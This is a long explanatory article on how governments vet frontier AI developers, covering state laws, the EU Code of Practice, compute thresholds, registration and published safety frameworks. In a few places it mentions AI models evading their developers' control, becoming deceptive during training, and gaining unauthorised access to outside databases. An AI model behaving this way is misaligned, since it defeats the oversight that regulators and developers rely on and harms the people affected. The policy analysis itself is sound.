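# Regulatory Vetting of AI Companies: Compliance Checks, Transparency and Accountability for Developers of Advanced AI

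## What it means to vet an AI company

Regulatory vetting of an AI company means checking whether a developer of very capable AI models handles their dangers well enough for a government to rely on it. These companies build frontier models, which are general-purpose systems, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, trained with more computing power than a threshold set in law. California enacted the first American statute on frontier models in September 2025. By early December 2026, New York and Illinois had followed, the European Union had its own rules in force, and several bills were pending in Congress.

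A regulator vetting an AI company must decide whether to rely on it, even though the company knows far more about its models than the regulator does and gains from releasing them quickly. The company chose and ran the tests, holds the results and the model, and employs most of the people who could explain them.

*Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, described the government's side of this gap before any of the state laws existed. It cited the policy researcher Alex Engler, who found that many agencies could not require companies to keep their data, code and models, could not subpoena them, and lacked the skill to audit them. It also cited a joint statement by federal regulators that the workings of some automated systems are unclear even to their developers. This second problem is more awkward, because even a regulator who knew everything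 the company knows would still lack whatever the company has not discovered about its own model.

### The company, the model and the use

An inspector can examine the company (its rules, its security, whether staff follow the procedures), the model (what it can do), or the use (who uses the model, for what, and under which limits). A good result on one is weak evidence about the others. A careful company can still train a model that would help a novice make a pathogen, and only tests of the model would show this. Testing the model will not reveal whether a thief could copy it from the company's servers. And a model harmless as a homework helper may be dangerous when it runs unsupervised on its developer's own research computers.

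California's Senate Bill 53 addresses all of these. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish standing company rules for managing catastrophic risk. It must also produce a report when it releases each new or substantially modified model, stating the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. The developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. All of these legal duties fall on the company, because a model cannot be fined. As a result, a regulator may end up assessing only the company's paperwork.

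### Disclosure, verification, permission

Governments also differ in how much they rely on the company's word. Under disclosure, the company tells the public or the regulator what it does, and no outsider has to confirm it. Under verification, an outsider checks what the company says. Under permission, the company may not go ahead until an authority agrees.

California and New York mostly require disclosure rather than approval. California's SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires a large developer to follow the rules it publishes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement. This seems a little closer to requiring permission, but the responsible office collects the statements and publishes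 a list of the companies that filed, without approving or rejecting the model.

Illinois has moved on to verification, requiring yearly outside audits from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats this step as part of a broader shift away from self-reporting. Permission, which would let the federal government block models it considers unsafe, is still only a proposal in Congress. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft that would grant this power.

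Each step up is harder to carry out. Disclosure is quick and takes little effort, but it is only as reliable as the company is candid. Verification needs outsiders with the skill and access to check the company's claims. Permission needs an authority that can judge a model in weeks and will take the blame both for approving a release that goes wrong and for holding back a useful product.

How closely AI companies are scrutinized is separate from whether anyone can enforce that scrutiny. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord in which the companies promised to hire independent external auditors. On paper, this is more than California requires, but the accord is voluntary. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding".

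### The basic terms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The three state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, and California and New York expressly count later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, while 10,000 such chips running continuously would take about four months. Compute is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

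Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns input into output. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the filters and monitoring that the company puts on its own service, which is why these laws repeatedly address weight security.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It might be a set of laboratory questions that shows how much the model would help someone make a pathogen, or a mock computer network where testers watch whether the model exceeds its instructions.

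Internal deployment means a company's use of a model inside its own operations, before or without public release. The statutes word this differently. In SB 53, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, so a company could use a new model to write its code for months without "deploying" it. The legislature partly addressed this by creating separate duties for what it calls internal use.

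Catastrophic risk has a narrow legal meaning. In California and New York it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
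- it carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out a great deal. A thousand AI-run thefts of $2 million each would cost $2 billion and still fall outside it if they counted as separate incidents. It also excludes information available elsewhere in similar form and lawful activity of the federal government, and it does not treat a fall in share value as property damage. So a company could pass vetting with a clean record and still sell a product that hurts its users in more ordinary ways, which other laws have to address.

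A safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes, is a company's published rules for finding and limiting catastrophic risks, and it applies across the company's models. A transparency report, which companies often call a system card, is published with a particular model. A large developer's report also summarises the risk assessments and their results.

Two kinds of outside check are easy to confuse. A compliance audit checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, while an adequacy assessment judges whether the safeguards are good enough, regardless of what the framework requires. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to add a filter to any model that scores above 60 per cent. A compliance auditor would request the test log, the score, and proof that the filter is running.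 An adequacy assessor would ask why the threshold is 60 per cent rather than 30, whether the test resembles anything a real attacker would ask, and how long the filter would hold out against someone determined to get around it.

A company can pass the compliance audit and fail the adequacy assessment. New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which may give companies a reason to promise little. Law firms already describe the Illinois audit in ways that could imply quite different jobs for the auditors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes it as an audit of compliance, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the auditors examine the models' risks and the company's mitigations.

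### The laws and promises so far

The American statutes grew out of a vetoed bill. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the present law, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts. Inside Global Tech's *California frontier AI working group issues final report on frontier model regulation* (2025) said the group's final report could inform the next attempt. The report did inform SB 53, which cites the group's principles in its opening findings.

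New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, then replaced the text with a version whose definitions follow California's almost word for word. The governor signed that version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk. Illinois followed, and because the three states' laws reach any developer whose models people there can use, Crowell & Moring regard them together as "essentially a national framework".

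Washington has produced less. The accord of September 2026 creates no legal duty. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

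| Date | Instrument | What it asks of developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Promises on testing, security and sharing information | Voluntary; now mainly history |
| 2024 | California SB 1047 | Stricter duties than SB 53 | Vetoed September 2024 |
| 2024–2025 | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties for general-purpose models; the Code is one way to meet them | Act in force, with these duties applying since August 2025; signing the Code is voluntary |
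| 29 September 2025 | California SB 53 | Disclosure and incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| 27 March 2026 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Disclosure, registration and incident reports | Passed; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus yearly outside audits | Passed; in force from 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
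| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Internal controls, external auditors, board committees | Voluntary |
| July–September 2026 | Federal bills, including the FRONTIER Act and a Senate draft | From national audit rules to a power to block models | Proposed |

### "Trust but verify" and the evidence dilemma

SB 53 is based on the idea of "trust but verify", an old arms-control phrase that Newsom's expert group adopted as the guiding ethos of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The fullest defence of this idea so far is in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, with Scott Singer as lead writer.

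Legislatures regulating AI face what has been called an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that acting early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. California's SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. It also gives government bodies the means to check the companies' claims. Legislators can then draw on what has been learned when they write the next law.

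A rule written early can become outdated, as the compute threshold in California's SB 53 could. The legislators acknowledged in the act that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Waiting is also risky. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, risks that people had called hypothetical.

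The two mistakes are not equally easy to repair, however. A legislature can amend a bad rule, even after companies and auditors have built their business around it, but it cannot undo an incident that kills fifty people. Anyone who thinks such an incident is fairly likely in the next few years will find a law that mainly gathers evidence too slow. The dilemma alone doesn't settle whether they are right, because that depends on how large the risk is, which is what the evidence is supposed to show.

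A more immediate weakness is that the evidence comes largely from the company being vetted. Under SB 53, the company sets its own risk thresholds, carries out its own assessments and sends the state summaries. It must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. Ziosi and colleagues accept part of this criticism, writing that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

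Finding people to do the verifying may be harder than writing the duty into law. The field is small, as later moves by the Carnegie report's contributors suggest. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### The steps, in order

An authority that vetted a company from start to finish would take the following steps. None of the three state laws yet covers all of them.

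1. Decide which companies the rules cover, and register them.
2. Set out what those companies must publish about their safety rules and their models.
3. Get access to what they do not publish, such as full test results, staff and the model itself.
4. Audit the company against the law and its own safety framework, which also means settling who may act as auditor and who pays.
5. Judge whether the safeguards are good enough, even where the company has kept every promise.
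6. Collect reports of trouble from the company, its employees and the public.
7. Decide whether a new model may go out, if the law gives anyone that power.
8. Enforce the duties, with penalties for companies that ignore them.

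## Which companies are covered and how they register

In California, New York and Illinois, a company becomes a frontier developer once it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. If the company and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it counts as a large frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

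New York replaced its compute-cost threshold with a revenue threshold, so older sources describe a different test. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes the test as it stood in July 2025, which covered a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. Loring's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that when the governor signed the bill in December 2025, lawmakers agreed to replace this test with a revenue requirement of $500 million, which appears in the amended text from the New York State Senate. The old test would cover a company that spends $300 million on training and has $50 million in revenue, but the new one leaves it outside the "large" group.

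The European Union sets its main threshold ten times lower and has no revenue test. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and the guidelines set out procedures for contesting either classification. The Commission uses 10^23 operations only as a rough indicator of whether a model is general-purpose, so a model that can only transcribe speech would stay outside the rules even at 10^24.

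The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold but classifies companies by their spending as well as their earnings. Only very large developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

| Rules | Training compute | Size of company, with affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois: large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year |
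| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Over 10^25, or designation by the Commission | No test |
| FRONTIER Act: large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act: very large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |

These tests cover different companies. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion on frontier models and earned $100 million in the past three years would be a small developer in the three states and a large one under the federal bill. A retail group with $600 million in yearly sales that spent $200 million on a single model just over the line would be large in the states and small under the federal bill. A laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing would not count as large anywhere in the United States, because the FRONTIER Act requires both revenue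 and spending. That gap is hard to justify, since a company without customers can still train a dangerous model or let someone steal it.

### Counting the operations

Developers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the chunks of text it learns from, each a little shorter than a word. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only the active ones.

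Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) operations, or 9.6 × 10^25. This is just under the American threshold and nearly ten times the European one. The developer may then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever earned a good score. If that adds 10 per cent, the total reaches 1.056 × 10^26, which exceeds the American threshold.

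All three state laws and the FRONTIER Act count the reinforcement learning toward the compute total, as they do fine-tuning. A rule that counted only the original run would not cover the same model, and it would leave out a growing share of compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that training after the original run once took around 1 per cent of the compute budget, and that by mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20 per cent.

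But the statutes leave other items open. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute that another model used to write training text, or count a stretch of training twice if it crashed and had to be rerun. Either choice could determine whether the model above is covered. Each row of the table below adds one item to the original run.

| Added to the original run | Total | Over 10^26? |
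|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Reinforcement learning worth 10 per cent | 1.056 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on 1.5 trillion tokens, counting only the corrections to the model | 9.96 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, counting also the compute for the model's attempts | 1.008 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Training repeated after crashes, worth 5 per cent | 1.008 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 3 trillion tokens of training text written by a model with 1 trillion active parameters | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes |

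The wording of the laws seems to include the computation used for a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, though none of them is explicit about this. The formula is also approximate because it omits some of the computation a model performs on long texts. A developer this close to the threshold could honestly conclude that it is above or below it, and one that wanted to stay below would have several defensible ways to do so.

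A company that has trained a model above the compute threshold remains a frontier developer in California and New York, where the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. Of its later models, only those above the threshold need a transparency report.

### Regulating the company or the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather avoid most of these calculations. They argue that the rules should apply to a company based on its own characteristics, most likely its annual spending on AI research. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

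One of their reasons is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Models of this type also do better when they have more time to think, but the compute this uses isn't counted because it comes after training. Another reason is that no research has found that models become especially dangerous at 10^26. Supporters of California's vetoed SB 1047 mostly defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4.

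Ball and Ramakrishnan think a law that covered models based on a dangerous property, such as deceiving their developers, would backfire for now, because a company could avoid coverage by not looking for that property.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks would not show up in tests of any single model. A company might fail to guard a valuable training method from foreign spies, or fail to screen an employee who later sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be riskier together than apart, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and the other is a weak model that has this knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail. American law regulates drugs one product at a time, but a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

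They also reject a third approach, regulating the uses of AI. Their example is a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI used in decisions such as hiring. On their reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Rules on use would also come too late for a model that became deceptive during training.

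One objection to regulating companies is that a developer could divide its research spending among several subsidiaries so that none reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such evasion, for instance through the common-control tests in banking law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. This seems right for now, while they count five to ten such firms in the United States.

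Ball and Ramakrishnan's answer to another objection is weaker. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a test based on high spending will miss the companies that build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the biggest developers would still pose distinct risks and need their own rules. That may be true, but it leaves the other companies unregulated, and they admit they have no very good answer for those.

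Measuring spending also has problems. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes money spent on security and evaluation, so a company that spends more on safety testing moves closer to the threshold. Still, accountants have more practice measuring expenditure than anyone has measuring training compute.

The American laws passed since then have combined the approaches. California, New York and Illinois identify frontier developers by their models and large ones by their revenue, then place the duties on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan had allowed that such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step. But the laws join their tests with "and", so a company that stays under any one threshold avoids the full duties. Joining the tests with "or", which Ball and Ramakrishnan mention as a possibility, would cover the well-funded laboratory without revenue, but also some companies that pose little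 risk.

### What a company files

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its fee. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the statement goes to the state's emergency management agency and must give:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business;
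- the address of its headquarters and of each office in the state;
- its significant owners;
- three contact persons, the first of whom is responsible for answering official inquiries.

The company renews the statement every year, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. Each developer pays a share of the cost of administering the law, and the agency publishes a list of those that have filed. New York's statement is nearly identical but lasts two years. The FRONTIER Act would create a yearly federal version, filed with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and listing every office in the United States. All three provide for daily fines for companies that do not file. California does not have a register of developers.

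A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or has done so in the past five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50 per cent, so many would have nobody to name. Oddly, this means that a developer that goes public will tell its AI regulator less than it did before. The regulator could look up some of the missing names, since securities law already requires large shareholders of listed companies to identify themselves.

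Bank supervisors collect similar facts and can act on them. In the euro area, the European Central Bank checks whether directors of large banks have the experience, reputation and time for the job, and can reject them. Anyone who wants to buy 10 per cent of a bank there needs approval first. American bank regulators can also block a purchase if they doubt the buyer's competence or integrity. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act's registration section, by contrast, give the regulator no power to reject a developer because of who owns or runs it.

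There is a case for not having a fitness test. Nobody has agreed on what makes a person fit to run an AI laboratory, and a government could use a vague standard against executives it dislikes. The list of owners still has some use without a test, since it might show that a foreign state holds a stake or that two supposedly separate developers have the same owners.

None of the three statements has to include the company's training compute or a list of its models, which is a more serious omission. Illinois and New York let their agencies ask for additional information, and these details would be the obvious ones to request. In the European Union, a provider must already notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of expecting to reach it, and must send its compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta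 won't sign code of practice*.

### Finding a model that nobody declared

A register lists the companies that registered, but checking on those that didn't is harder. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, California must review its definitions every year and aim for ones that outsiders can verify and that companies can apply to themselves before they begin training.

A run of 10^26 operations is large enough to be visible in chip use, spending and electricity demand. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and averages 40 per cent of that in practice. The run then needs about 69 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for nearly five months. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs about $140 million. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the 20,000 chips draw 28 megawatts.

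Cloud bills would reveal a purchase on this scale, unless the company had divided the work among several providers. They would not show what the chips were used for, and the 69 million chip-hours could have gone into answering customers' questions instead of training. A developer that owns its chips has no cloud bill, so the regulator would need sales records from the chip maker. Those records would show how many chips the company could have used, which limits how much training it could have done but does not prove that any particular run took place.

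Electricity records are weaker evidence. A steady 28-megawatt load would stand out at a small data centre, but ordinary variation could hide it on a one-gigawatt campus, where it is less than 3 per cent of the total. Financial accounts can confirm total spending, so they suit the FRONTIER Act's test well, but they appear months late and may combine dozens of training runs in one figure.

Once a company has declared a training run, the regulator can check the declared compute by calculating it in two ways, both set out in an annex to the European Commission's guidelines. A hardware-based estimate uses the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran, while an architecture-based estimate uses the design of the model, as in the formula above. Suppose a developer declares 9.6 × 10^25 operations based on its model's size and data, but the estimate from its chip logs is 1.5 × 10^26. The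 difference might come from failed experiments or from reinforcement learning that the developer left out, and the regulator can ask the developer which it was.

A more demanding method is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and settings it used between them. An inspector picks a few intervals at random, reruns the training and checks that each starting copy leads to the next saved one. Chips do not reproduce such calculations exactly, so the inspector has to allow for small differences. The inspector also needs access to model weights, which the developer has good reason to guard. A match would confirm only the run that the developer declared. To rule out a hidden run, the inspector would have to account for all of the developer's chips over the whole period.

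Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this kind of investigation is worthwhile, warning that it would burden companies and use up scarce government staff without making anyone much safer. Their criticism is fair when applied to auditing every developer's chips, but less persuasive for the few companies that report a figure just below the threshold, where one request for chip logs could settle the question. However, the registration sections in Illinois and New York give the agencies no express right to cloud, chip or electricity records, so the first sign of an undeclared model may well come from an employee.

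### How developers stay outside the rules

As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take 5 × 10^25 in two years, and the American laws would no longer cover it. The FRONTIER Act deals badly with this because the Under Secretary could only raise its thresholds, despite having to account for efficiency gains and set the thresholds where they best capture the developers whose activities pose catastrophic risk. Lowering a threshold would take another act of Congress. The European Commission has more flexibility because it can designate a model that falls below 10^25 operations.

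Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers, to get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. None of the American definitions mentions distillation. If regulators counted only the compute used to train the small model, it would fall far below the compute threshold. This gap in coverage would become apparent when a model from an unregistered company did as well on independent tests as models from registered ones.

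It is also unclear whether a company that modifies somebody else's model is covered. If a start-up downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and adds a trivial amount of fine-tuning, at a cost of a few hundred dollars, it may become a frontier developer, because the total includes the original run. The start-up could reply that it did not perform that run. The Illinois General Assembly's draft *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) would have released the original developer from responsibility for versions made by unaffiliated people, and covered those people if they met the definition themselves. The enacted law does not contain this clause.

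The laws count a parent company's revenue only if the parent controls the developer. A technology group that owns 30 per cent of a laboratory and supplies all its chips may not legally control it, in which case the laboratory's revenue is counted alone. The state laws cover control "directly or indirectly", but the federal FRONTIER Act refers only to control through an intermediary. Read literally, the Act would leave out a parent that owns its laboratory directly, which Congress almost certainly does not intend.

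New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models of any size.

Models that companies keep for their own use are the hardest for regulators to find. The American definitions depend on training, so they include unreleased models, and the registration rules apply to developing a model as well as deploying it. But New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it would not apply to a model that a company trained and used entirely elsewhere. The European Union's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, so a regulator who suspects that one exists has little evidence to examine beyond the company's chips, spending and staff.

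## What companies must publish

California already requires large frontier developers to publish two main documents: a standing safety framework and a transparency report for each new frontier model. New York and Illinois will require both too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

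The European Union's equivalent is the Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of its voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under this chapter, companies give most of the detail to the AI Office and publish a summary at most.

### The safety framework

In AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, the framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. In the New York State Senate's text, it must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten, while Illinois kept California's wording. The difference could matter in court, because a company might truthfully say that it approaches a subject case by case but would struggle to defend that as a detailed description.

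Most of the other rules depend on the risk thresholds, which are the levels of ability at which the company treats a model as potentially catastrophic. The company chooses the thresholds and may set several tiers. Under the European Code, the company also chooses its tiers but must justify them. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. This gives the AI Office some warning and a forecast it can later compare with what happened.

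Mitigations are the safeguards that a company adds when a model turns out to be dangerous, such as filters on its answers or limits on who may use it. Under the state laws, the framework must describe how the company bases mitigations on its risk assessments and how it reviews whether those mitigations are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. The Code calls for a firmer commitment, a description of the safeguards that each risk tier would require. A company that has not committed in advance will choose safeguards after seeing the assessment results, probably with a release date approaching.

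The state laws require companies to explain how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering by outsiders or their own staff. It is a little unclear whether this covers a model that the public can use through a website but whose weights the company keeps. The sensible reading is that it does, since a thief would want those weights. The Code's security rules are more specific about the attackers, so a security team can test its defences against them. The Code's glossary describes non-state outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company.

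The states require "internal governance practices" to make sure that staff carry out the framework, without specifying them. The Code describes one arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient, in which a board committee oversees the risks and the executives who run research and products manage them. Another executive, who runs neither, monitors the work, and an internal audit function or similar body checks it for the board. Separating the jobs is meant to keep the person who wants to release the model from being the only one judging whether it is safe.

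The framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company publishes its policy on these risks, but it sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state confidentially, normally every three months. California lets the company set a different reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois must agree to the change.

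The remaining subjects are industry standards, the use of outside assessors, the response to critical safety incidents, and updates. A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. None of the three laws requires notice before the change, so a company could apparently relax a rule on 1 March, release a model under the relaxed rule on 5 March, and publish the change and its reasons on 30 March. A prosecutor might argue that the published version bound the company until the company replaced it, but the statutes do not settle this question.

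The Code gives companies less freedom to change their frameworks. Signatories must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, with a log of what they changed and why. They must also keep the framework "state-of-the-art", which makes it harder to defend a change that only weakens it.

### One requirement, written two ways

Suppose a developer has to describe its threshold for cyberattacks. It could write:

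> We continuously assess whether our models show advanced cyber capabilities, and we apply heightened safeguards where these could pose a catastrophic risk.

In California this would probably count as describing an approach. But it is hard to imagine any evidence that would show the company had broken it, because it names no test, no level and no deadline. The company could instead write:

> Before release we test each model, with its refusals removed, on 40 simulated company networks, making ten attempts on each. If it takes full control of at least eight networks, in one or more attempts on each, we do not release it until the safeguards in Annex B are running and the chief risk officer has signed the test report.

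An inspector can check this by asking for the 400 logs, counting the networks, confirming that the safeguards were running and comparing the signature date with the release date.

The scoring rule matters as much as the threshold of eight networks. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten on every network will take over about four of the 40 if it gets a single attempt at each, and so stay below the threshold. If it gets ten attempts at each, its chance of at least one success on any given network is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, so it will take over about 26 and exceed the threshold. A company that published the threshold but not the number of attempts could test the same model both ways and report whichever result it preferred.

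Precision makes a promise checkable, but eight networks may still be far too many.

### The transparency report

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a basic report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report lists the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions, but these details give little information about how dangerous the model is.

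A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all of this in the system card it would have published anyway.

The laws do not specify how long or detailed a summary must be. "The model did not reach our threshold for biological risk" is arguably a summary of a result, although it leaves out the score, the test and how hard the testers tried. The item on outside evaluators is also easy to satisfy, because a company that used none can say so. The company also has some control over when it must publish a report. A modified model needs a new one only if the modification is substantial, and the company explains in its framework how it decides that.

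The European equivalent, called a Model Report, is much more detailed. For each relevant evaluation, the company must tell the AI Office how it ran and scored the test, how it drew out the model's full abilities and, where possible, how the scores compare with those of humans. It must describe the limitations of its safeguards and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. It must also attach any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. If no outsider evaluated the model, the company must justify that.

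The company must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. These let an official see what the test was like and whether the scoring made sense, but they are unlikely to reveal rare failures. If 2 per cent of a model's answers are dangerous, five random samples have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one (1 − 0.98^5). A 95 per cent chance would require about 150 samples. The AI Office can ask for more than five, and should do so in close cases.

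Europe's regulator should therefore know far more than the public does. Signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. California, by contrast, receives little information about released models that isn't also public.

According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide to the signed act by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify claims about the models more easily. This is useful because a researcher could collect every company's results automatically, but the results would still be hard to compare because each company may use its own tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly finds that comparable transparency reports under OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law depend on prerequisites the blueprint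 does not state.

SB 53 sets no common format, test or scale for the reports it requires, though California's legislature seems to have wanted them to be comparable. The law's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published; describes how the company "approaches" ten subjects | Published; describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | As in California | Goes to the AI Office; must be "state-of-the-art"; public summary if necessary |
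| Risk thresholds | Company sets them | Company sets them | Company sets them | Company sets and justifies them, and forecasts when it will pass the next tier |
| Model weights | Practices for protecting unreleased weights | Same | Same | A security goal, and how the company's measures meet it |
| Internal use | Policy published; risk summaries go to the state in confidence, and the company may set another reasonable schedule | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | As in New York | Framework must take into account models the company uses itself |
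| Framework changes | Published with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Sent to the AI Office within five business days, with a change log |
| Risk assessments and results | Summaries published by release | Same | Same, in machine-readable form | Detailed results and sample outputs go to the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later if it accepts an interim report |
| Part played by outsiders | Extent of their involvement | Same | Same | Their available reports, or a justification for using none |
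| Redactions | Allowed on listed grounds; company gives reasons and keeps the original for five years | Same | Same, but the yearly auditor sees the originals | AI Office gets an unredacted framework; cuts to Model Reports only where national security law requires them |
| False or misleading statements | Banned, except when made reasonably and in good faith | Same | Same | No separate ban |

### Redactions and false statements

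In all three states, a developer may remove what it needs to to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away. It keeps the full text for five years.

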